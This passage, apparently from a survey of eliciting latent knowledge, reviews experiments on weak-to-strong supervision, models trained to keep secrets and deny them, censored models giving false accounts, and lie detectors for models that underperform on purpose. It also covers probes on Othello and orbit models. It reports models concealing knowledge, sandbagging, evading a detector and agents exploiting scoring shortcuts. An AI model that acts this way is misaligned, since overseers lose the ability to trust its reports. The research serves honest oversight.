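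Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were similar in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

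Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help everywhere, and it sometimes hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in ability.

### How far the student copied its supervisor's mistakes

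A student that reproduced every one of the small model's mistakes would have fitted its training labels perfectly, so this experiment gives an outright advantage to a simulator of the small model, the counterpart of a human simulator. The researchers measured copying by how often the student and its supervisor, the small model, agreed. Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A student that was always right would agree with it on those 70. If the two agree on 80, the student must have repeated at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

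Agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high in all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students did copy some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Rewarding confidence reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched its training labels.

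When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy also often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the true answers. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data the student would copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which training stops before the student has fully absorbed its supervisor's errors.

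This agrees with Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes, which concerns agents that fit the evaluator's verdicts as well as possible. The students probably beat their supervisors in part because their training stopped before they fit the verdicts that closely. Incomplete training is an odd foundation for safety, since more thorough training would make the reporter worse.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why copying may be a bigger problem with human overseers. First, their students had never learned to predict small language models, whereas a model trained on human writing gets plenty of practice at predicting people. They cite ARC's human simulator on this point. Second, the students had read text in which people performed similar tasks, which may have made the students' ability easier to draw out.

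To test the second point, the researchers used students that had learned from unlabeled images, with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. The students still did far better than AlexNet. This setup removes human examples from the students' earlier training, but anyone can still see what is in the photographs.

One result bears directly on truth probes. On a selection of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on those answers. Fine-tuning the model on the weak supervisor's flawed labels before training the probe raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, so the flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the activations. However, the probe still had to be trained on correct answers, which the vault's owner would not have.

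### What later work found

The vault's overseer labels simple scenes, but the reporter has to work on complicated ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain weak-to-strong training fails when the test data differ from the training data in this way, and often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. The paper's proposed method learns how much to rely on each of several supervisors, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data.

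Another remedy, used in *Trust Functions* (2026), is to train a small network to predict which of the supervisor's labels are reliable, then train the student only on those. The student does nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. However, the small network is itself trained on correct labels, which people could supply only for scenes they can judge.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically why a supervisor's accuracy says little about what its student will learn. They study linear learners, which absorb the errors they are able to represent and filter out the rest. In the main case,

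student's error = F + R,

where F is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, and R is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. Suppose the supervisor has a squared error of 5, made up of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and F is 2. A student that can represent only the smaller part ends up with an error of 3 and beats its supervisor. One that can represent only the larger part ends up with 6 and does worse. By this reasoning, a model that is very good at representing human mistakes would be a poor student of people, although real language models are not linear learners.

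Li and Cai also construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students. In one world a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. No procedure can distinguish the two worlds without some correct labels. This is ARC's tie again, derived for supervisors that make mistakes. Li and Cai find that a few correct labels can be enough, but there are no correct labels for the transistor attack.

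The best scores so far come from research by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on the problem, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods to predict preferences between chatbot replies, and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

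One of the agents' methods recovered 93% with the help of a truth probe. It trains CCS probes on the student's activations without labels and keeps the one with the lowest loss. CCS doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so the method picks the end that agrees with the weak supervisor most of the time. The supervisor therefore only has to be right more often than not. But the method can't rule out a probe that reads the supervisor's opinion instead of the truth, since such a probe would agree with the supervisor even more often.

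There are reasons to discount the figure of 97%. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct answers influenced which methods they chose. They also exploited shortcuts, such as the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem is often right. The best method carried over to maths and coding tasks, but when the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a production model, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly.

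### Planted secrets

In weak-to-strong experiments, nobody can be sure what the student knew beforehand. Planting the knowledge removes that doubt. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another denied knowing the user's gender but gave advice suited to a woman or, in a second version, to a man. The third followed an extra instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but would not reveal what the instruction was.

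All three models used their secrets about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the secrets openly. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret from a conversation and the output of an elicitation method.

The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. The auditor could begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret had less effect. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. They worked poorly on the secret word until the researchers asked for it in another language.

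Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. One converts activations from the middle layers into the words the model seems likely to produce. Another, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations into features that people can often interpret. Cywiński and colleagues think these tools fell short because a model can refuse a question without recalling its secret, in which case the activations contain little information about it. The activations contained more in fuller conversations, where the model was using its secret.

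The researchers did not test a truth probe, but they found that artificial models can make internal tools look more effective than they are. In an earlier draft, the training data for two of the models contained no unrelated conversation. This left conspicuous traces in the activations and made the tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat.

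The Base64 model imitates the transistor attack on a very small scale. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, so the overseer lacked the knowledge the trick depended on. The auditor still recovered the instruction by getting the Base64 model to finish a sentence. But Base64 is a public standard that any programmer can decode, and the model had been trained to hide a sentence it could already express in words, whereas ARC's predictor may never have expressed its knowledge of transistors in words.

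### Facts that a model withholds

Some released models withhold facts without having been trained to do so for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, and Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used such models to test elicitation in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Qwen3 models often give false accounts when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs or the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes give correct ones, so they evidently have the information.

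The researchers wrote 90 test questions and drew up more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, and another model checked them. Several methods drew out more of the truth:

- writing the prompt as plain text, without the markers that normally separate user and assistant
- showing the model 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions
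- fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects

For the smaller of the two main models, honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts recovered over ten answers from 26% to 73%. No method eliminated false answers. The first two methods also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. Having the model write the user's turn mostly failed, although it had worked very well on the planted secrets.

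Some of these methods may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with unrelated chat and fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also made answers more truthful. Disrupting the censorship helps an auditor of these models, but it would not work on a human simulator, which has no censorship to disrupt because it was never trained to withhold anything.

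### Do probes beat simply asking?

Casademunt and colleagues compared a linear probe with a very simple lie detector. They showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. The probe did worse than this method on the 32-billion-parameter model and about as well on the 8-billion-parameter one, but it took less computation because the model didn't have to write a long assessment. The wording of the question mattered, though. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

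The probe's training data consisted of 306 pairs in which the same statement appears once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The labels recorded the instruction, not whether the statement was true. Casademunt and colleagues take the probe's success on censored topics as evidence that the models represent the truth of what they say. But the probe could instead have detected something like an intention to mislead, in which case it would not catch a reporter that sincerely repeats what people believe.

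Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed a technique from police work. In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto does this with multiple-choice questions. For each question the model is known to answer correctly, the method takes the activations at the correct option and subtracts the average of those at the wrong options. The mean of these differences gives a direction w. On a new question, each option j gets the score

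r_j = x_j · w,

where x_j stands for the activations at that option, and the highest score marks the answer the model recognises. If the four options score 0.2, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model chooses the third, the method reads the second as the concealed answer. The difference of 0.8 between the two serves as a warning.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer wrongly. The method recovered the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models did not know and 25% expected from guessing. After an unlearning procedure removed the knowledge from one model, the method's success rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the level for unknown questions. Adding the direction to the activations at a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model seems to use what the direction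 represents. The method failed on a model trained specifically to evade it.

Dingeto also found that one probe only appeared to work. On questions with two options, it identified the concealed answer almost perfectly, scoring 0.985, but it did so by reading the model's output and choosing the other option. When Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, it did no better than chance.

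A second paper from the same month, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), examines how well hidden such knowledge is. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times and was right exactly half the time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

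The model's output contained most of this information too. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". The difference was always positive, which is why the model always said "yes", but it was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Used as a classifier, the difference had an AUROC of 0.887. Raising the threshold for a "yes" from zero to a fitted value increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Letting the model reason at length increased its accuracy to 90.2%, which matched the probe's.

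The table gives AUROCs for the best detector that uses only the model's outputs and for one that reads its activations. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because Dingeto measured how well each detector separates concealed answers from unknown ones, while Villuri and colleagues measured how well it separates valid conclusions from invalid ones.

| Model | Study | Outputs only | Activations |
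|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to underperform | Dingeto | 0.645 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ability locked behind a password | Dingeto | 0.845 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ability blocked by altering its internals | Dingeto | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | Villuri and colleagues | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | Villuri and colleagues | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | Villuri and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.989 |

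Probes usually have a small advantage here, which nearly disappears on the logic task as models get larger. Dingeto found that activations help most when a model gives its false answer confidently. Together with the results on secrets and censorship, these findings suggest that anyone auditing a current language model should first try asking it a well-chosen question or giving it an unfinished sentence to complete.

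The advice may not carry over to ARC's cases. A language model has read many examples of people stating the facts in these tests, so it can easily produce the right answer, but nobody has described the transistor attack. If the model has learned to answer as people would, improving the question would only elicit a better account of what people think, not what the model knows.

### Facts that nobody knew

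In every experiment so far, the researchers had the answers. A stricter test would be to train a truth probe on statements already known to be true or false, then apply it to statements that people settle only later, such as forecasts or mathematical conjectures. The model would need to be trained before those later answers were known.

Such a test can mislead if it reports only overall accuracy. Suppose experts have opinions on 100 open conjectures and turn out to be right about 80 of them. A probe that tracks expert opinion would score 80%, which could be mistaken for foresight. Only the 20 conjectures that the experts misjudged can distinguish that probe from one that tracks the truth, so a useful test has to report results on those 20 separately.

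The model must also know the answer. A conjecture is already true or false, but a model that has never worked out which has no latent knowledge to elicit. With forecasts, nothing the model has seen may settle the outcome, in which case its honest answer is a probability. A low score in either case could mean that the model doesn't know the answer. The experimenter would need a task that the model does better because it has the fact right, which is the use condition again.

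An easier test would use questions whose accepted answers turn out to be wrong. For example, a model might answer unpublished physics problems, and several answers first marked wrong might prove right because the human solutions contain errors. On those problems, a reporter that imitated the experts would at first score higher than an honest one. But if the physicists can recognise their errors when they look again, they only overlooked something they could understand, like the watcher who never thought of vulnerability number 9.

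In chess, researchers have tested ideas that people lacked. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person. They then used example positions to teach these concepts to grandmasters, who got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. This supports the hope that an overseer can learn from a superhuman model. It is weaker evidence about honest reporting, since AlphaZero made no reports and had no overseer to deceive. The concepts were also within human reach, since grandmasters could learn them from examples.

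Neither the chess study nor the language-model experiments above hid an event whose mechanism people could not understand. A researcher could build such an experiment around a physical process. For example, a predictor could forecast microscope images of cells treated with a dye that normally fades when a cell dies. In some samples, a process that biologists don't understand would keep the dye bright in dead cells, and the predictor would have learned the signs that this will happen. The experimenter would train a reporter to say whether a cell is alive, using only samples that biologists judge correctly from the images, and then test it on the misleading ones. Trying to grow the cells afterwards would show which had been alive, even if no one could explain why the dye stayed bright.

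### The cost of explaining

ARC argued that a well-taught overseer might still miss the transistor attack because explaining a predictor's knowledge could take far more computation than training the predictor. ARC wants training a predictor and teaching people what it knows to take little more computation than training the predictor alone. The objection would be strong if the ratio between the two climbed steadily as predictors improved.

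The experiments on weak supervisors and concealed facts do not measure how much it takes to teach an overseer what a stronger system knows. Wen and colleagues spent $18,000 searching for training methods, and no one learned anything about the tasks themselves. The chess result shows that some of a superhuman system's knowledge can be taught, but ARC's objection concerns whatever remains untaught when the budget runs out. A game would be a practical place to start measuring, because researchers could train a series of increasingly strong players and record how much computation it takes to bring people, or a fixed weaker program, up to each player's standard of judgement.

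### Which conditions were met

The planted secrets satisfy the use condition most clearly, since the models needed them to give their hints or follow their instructions. Dingeto's intervention on the activations is also good evidence of use. The exam questions and the weak-to-strong tasks show only that the model has an ability, not that it relies on a particular hidden fact while doing something else.

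Easy-to-hard training met the clean labels condition because it used no answers to hard questions. Plain weak-to-strong training also met it, although some of the improved methods were chosen using true answers. Villuri and colleagues' probe did not meet it, because they trained the probe on correct labels for the task it was tested on.

Weak-to-strong training meets the tie condition better than any other experiment here. The overseer supplies the labels, so a student fits them best by copying the overseer's mistakes. The students copied some mistakes and avoided others. The experiments with planted secrets and censored facts have no such tie, because those models withheld the truth without having learned to report an overseer's beliefs.

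The transistor attack also requires knowledge that no human has, and none of the experiments with language models meet this requirement. Their hidden facts were in an answer key, a public code or the world's newspapers. These experiments are partial counterparts of the attack, because the overseer lacked knowledge that other people had.

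## Has a model whose concepts differ from ours been tested?

In the transistor attack, the predictor has information the overseer lacks, but part of its internal state may still represent the diamond, whereas in an ontology mismatch there may be no such part. Christiano and colleagues' most exact example of a mismatch is an imaginary universe in which one can write out both reporters and compare their sizes.

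### A universe made of cells

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In ARC's example, these rules are the only laws of physics, but the people who live there see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

From these counts, the people have worked out a list of objects. Type A has size 4 and stays still, type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and type E has size 13 and moves along the grid. When objects collide, they turn into what the people call "active", which grows and shrinks at random and sends out a new D on 2% of steps. Each lettered type is an exact pattern of cells (D appears to be what players of the game call a glider), but the people have never seen the patterns.

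The predictor has learned the rules. Its internal state is a set of possible cell-by-cell histories of the whole grid, each with a probability, and includes no variable for a D. The predictor drops any history that conflicts with the counts so far and uses the rest to forecast future counts.

Suppose the overseer asks whether a D will be in a certain block at time 30, and the predictor still considers three histories possible. The figures are illustrative.

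| What the cells do | Predictor's probability | Is the pattern for D in the block? | Overseer's probability of a D after seeing the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glider crosses into the block | 0.2 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Five cells die next door and five unrelated ones appear here | 0.7 | No | 0.9 |
| Neither count changes | 0.1 | No | 0 |

The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it, which gives 0.2. The human simulator turns each history into counts, works out what a person would conclude from them, and takes the average:

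0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81.

In everyday scenes, five cells that seem to move are nearly always a D, so the two reporters give the same answers and the overseer's labels fit both.

### Why the translator can end up larger

The translator needs a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for every object, while the simulator needs the people's rules about how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues assume that everything else either reporter does requires few resources, so the comparison depends on whether the dictionary or the rules require more.

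If the objects consist of more cells, the dictionary grows in proportion. The rules grow more slowly, because "moves in a straight line" is about as long for a huge object as for a small one. The translator's computing time also grows in proportion, because it has to check every cell in a pattern to find it. People who deal with larger objects would presumably also see the world in coarser blocks, so their computing time would grow more slowly.

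Suppose an object has n cells, and that specifying the translator takes n numbers and specifying the simulator takes 10,000 + √n. The translator then takes 1,000 numbers for 1,000 cells and a million for a million cells, while the simulator takes about 10,032 and 11,000. Training that favors the smaller reporter would therefore produce the translator, which is the honest reporter, for objects of up to about 10,100 cells and the simulator for larger ones, even though the laws of physics and the overseer's question are the same.

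ARC objects to rewarding reporters that work with only one predictor, because a bad reporter could easily memorise its predictor. The example also helps to explain why this could be easy, since a few short rules describe the grid's behaviour, however many cells it has.

Christiano and colleagues suggest one way to shorten the dictionary. For a predictor that models the world in quarks, the reporter would contain a few facts about diamond, for instance that it is rare, hard and sparkly and comes from the Earth's mantle, instead of the full pattern for it. A search would then find the arrangement of quarks that fits everything else people know. But the human simulator also fits everything people know about diamonds, so the search would need some restriction that excludes it. ARC did not know whether a suitable one exists.

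### Three kinds of mismatch

In the Game of Life, the AI's concepts are finer than the overseer's, as they are in the example of atoms and solid objects. ARC's AI that forecasts society has coarser concepts, with no variables for individual people. It should still predict well what each person will say, because it can observe speech. A human simulator needs little more than these predictions and could reuse much of what the predictor already computes, so training might produce one instead of a translator.

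ARC worried most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours. Christiano and colleagues pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise only some of the computation, and thought that models might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human ability. ARC estimated that ontology mismatch might be 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty, with learned optimisers as the other large part. It was sceptical of research that assumes away one of these problems to study the other, because the line between them is blurred.

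### Why truth probes hardly reach this case

Almost every experiment described so far used a language model. Such models learn from human writing, which already organises facts using concepts such as "capital", "diamond" and "true", and truth probes are trained on labelled statements in the same vocabulary. A successful linear probe shows that the model's concept was not badly mismatched with ours, but a probe may fail because the model lacks the concept or because it stores the concept in a form that no single direction captures.

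Language models from different developers even seem to store some concepts in matching ways. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fitted linear maps between their activations using neutral sentences. They then carried probes for truthfulness and for positive sentiment from one model to another through these maps. The share of performance that survives is

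(AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the model's own probe − 0.5).

For example, if a model's own probe scores 0.80 and a transferred one scores 0.76, the share is 0.26/0.30, or 87%. The actual shares were between 81% and 91%. Directions for changing a model's behaviour transferred less well in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria. The models may therefore be more alike in where a concept can be read than in how they use it.

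The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues also assumes that the model shares our concepts. A better test needs a model that learned about its subject from something other than human descriptions. Models can learn this way from board games and simulated physics, where the rules are simple enough for experimenters to know the truth.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, changing them to the player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as "D3, E3". The moves were random legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn. The model became almost perfect at predicting which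 moves were legal, although its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

The researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board anyway by training probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly and small nonlinear networks did well, which suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way.

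*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation. Othello-GPT makes both players' moves in turn and records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of that square at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
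| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the model.

The direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe can't track black across moves, because a weighted sum of activations can't reverse its reading according to whose turn it is. A person who knows the turn can convert the answer at once, so the mismatch with our concepts is real but very small. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) suggests that the model's encoding is even closer to ours, since the probes for different squares share a structure in which square and colour are separate concepts.

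The human concept was therefore easy to recover. A probe could not have learned a human simulator instead, because a program computed the true board for every label and nobody had a mistaken view of the game to simulate.

The 75% is still a reason for caution about linear probes. Suppose an overseer labels discs as black or white from a blurred camera picture, and the model also has a simple direction for what the picture will show. A linear probe can express that direction but not the correct translation, so allowing only simple probes would rule out the honest reporter. A probe trained on the overseer's labels would then learn to report what the picture shows, even if all the labels were correct.

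### Can the model work with its own board?

A probe can find a board representation that the model does not use, so Nanda and colleagues tested for use by editing the representation. For example, they added the probe's direction for "mine" to make the model treat an opponent's disc as the current player's own. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. No other experiment on latent knowledge has better evidence that a model uses what a probe finds.

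The board also seems to have only one linear representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a probe with an accuracy of 99.4%. After the researchers erased the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three options. In Roger's experiments with truth probes, by contrast, 20 successive directions at right angles to each other all classified statements well.

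Yet the model does not always use its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computes all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the model uses both the representation and a shortcut.

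Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested something closer to ARC's reporter, namely what a model learns easily from a small amount of new data. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned their own Othello models on a few examples, and looked at the outputs for other games. A model that represents games as boards should give the same output for two games that lead to the same board, and often different outputs for games that lead to different boards.

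On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.708 for a transformer with no previous training on Othello. It scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.843 for the other transformer, so learning to play had made it more likely to confuse boards. Like the other types of network in the study, it tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the whole board, the drawings often had discs in the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves.

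These results are consistent with those from the probes. The linear probes needed about 100,000 training samples to settle, and with enough correct labels a probe can find a board that the model doesn't readily apply to a new task. ARC's reporter, however, would have to learn from easy scenes and answer questions about harder ones, so its success would depend heavily on which concepts the model readily applies to new cases. If the model groups together all the situations that call for the same prediction, it may not clearly represent the difference that the overseer is asking about.

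### Planets without forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits would arrive at anything like this force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.

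They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet of our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data. Its answers were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the model's outputs. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's formula every time.

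Part of this apparently severe mismatch came from the input format. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the published model and found that a linear fit recovered the true coordinates from its symbols with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents space poorly can hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

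Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain numerical coordinates and added noise to the training data, which kept small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the model could see, and used linear probes to look for Newton's force and for the quantities that define an ellipse's shape, such as its length and width. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Past positions the model sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
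|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the model behaves like a Newtonian calculation, which needs only the present motion and the force. With 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. One design choice can thus lead two networks of the same kind to organise the same task around different concepts. The network with the longer record also made better long-range predictions, so a developer who wanted accuracy would have picked it, even though it represented force less exactly.

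This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a controlled mismatch. But the overseer's concept never disappeared, since even at an R² of 0.9 a linear probe reads the force fairly well. The sun's position and gravitational strength are also fixed in these simulations, so a planet's position determines the force on it. A reporter slightly more complex than a linear probe could calculate the force from the coordinates without using the predictor.

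Neither orbit study had to rule out a human simulator, because the labels were true forces from the physics simulation's equations and no observer misjudged them. The researchers also knew both sets of concepts in advance. They looked for ellipses because Kepler had described them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe only finds what somebody already knows to look for. If a model's concepts differed from ours in a messier way, nobody would have a list of its concepts to compare with ours.

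### Sums on a spiral

In a different kind of example, language models reach an ordinary answer by a strange method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent numbers as points on a helix, a spring-shaped curve, and add them using what the researchers call the "Clock" algorithm.

A simplified version uses a dial with ten positions. The number 27 sits at position 7, or 252 degrees, and 45 sits at position 5, or 180 degrees. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, or position 2. This matches the last digit of 27 + 45 = 72. The distance along the helix tracks the size of the number, which the dial alone doesn't show.

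In the model the researchers examined most closely, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. The helix has nine adjustable parameters, but at some layers it described the activations better than the 27 directions along which the activations vary most.

Schoolchildren don't add this way, but the sum can still be read from the model's activations. Likewise, in the experiments on Bob's faulty arithmetic, probes recovered the correct result very well, although nobody had checked how the models calculated it. An unfamiliar algorithm need not cause an ontology mismatch, because a reporter only has to find the result. A human simulator would also have given the same answer here, since any competent person would say the correct sum.

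Other models may use less tidy methods. Vafa and colleagues cite studies of arithmetic and of Othello that found "bags of heuristics", collections of partial rules without one coherent scheme. This is closer to the messy mismatch that worried ARC, but people can state and check the answers to these problems too.

### Do capable models arrive at the same concepts?

If all good models of the world end up with similar concepts, ontology mismatch may never become serious. The "platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the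 models are converging to.

The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. Each picture was matched with the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and its caption with the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score was the share of the ten that appeared in both lists. It was higher for more capable language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with far more candidates. With 1,024 pairs, the score for one pair of models was 0.135, a little over one shared neighbour in ten. With 15 million, it was 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car to the same other car because nothing is closer. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead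 of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The gain in agreement from stronger language models also levelled off for recent ones.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised another objection to the measurements. Some similarity scores rise simply because a network is wider, or because a deeper network has more layers to choose the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that no real relationship remained, and measured how high the scores still were. After the correction, the trend towards similarity across the whole space largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

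Two later papers reopened the question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the corrected scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, and separates the pattern of relations between items from the distances between them. It finds agreement on a larger scale in spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) then showed that about 88% of the links two such trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour counts.

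Shi and colleagues also found problems with the other critiques. Applying the correction to the best match over all layers can remove a trend, and in one family of models it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the corrected measure of overall similarity kept the direction of its original trend. Agreement falls on large collections at least partly because the comparison covers ever smaller distances. They conclude that the four studies applied tests of different strictness to the same models, and that convergence across the whole space remains an open question.

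### A dictionary without labels

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which, unlike comparing neighbours, produces a translator between models that turn a whole text into a single vector. The method receives a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets come from different texts, and the method receives no information about which vectors correspond.

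The method learns to translate between the two kinds of vector through a common space. Training has three aims: other networks should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, a vector translated there and back should return to its starting point, and translation should preserve the distances between texts. When the researchers compared translated vectors with 8,192 candidates, the closest candidate was the right one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

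On medical records, which differ from the training texts, the same translators ranged from 1% to 100%, with several pairs of models below 15%. So a translation that works on familiar material can fail badly in unfamiliar scenes, where the vault's owner would need it most.

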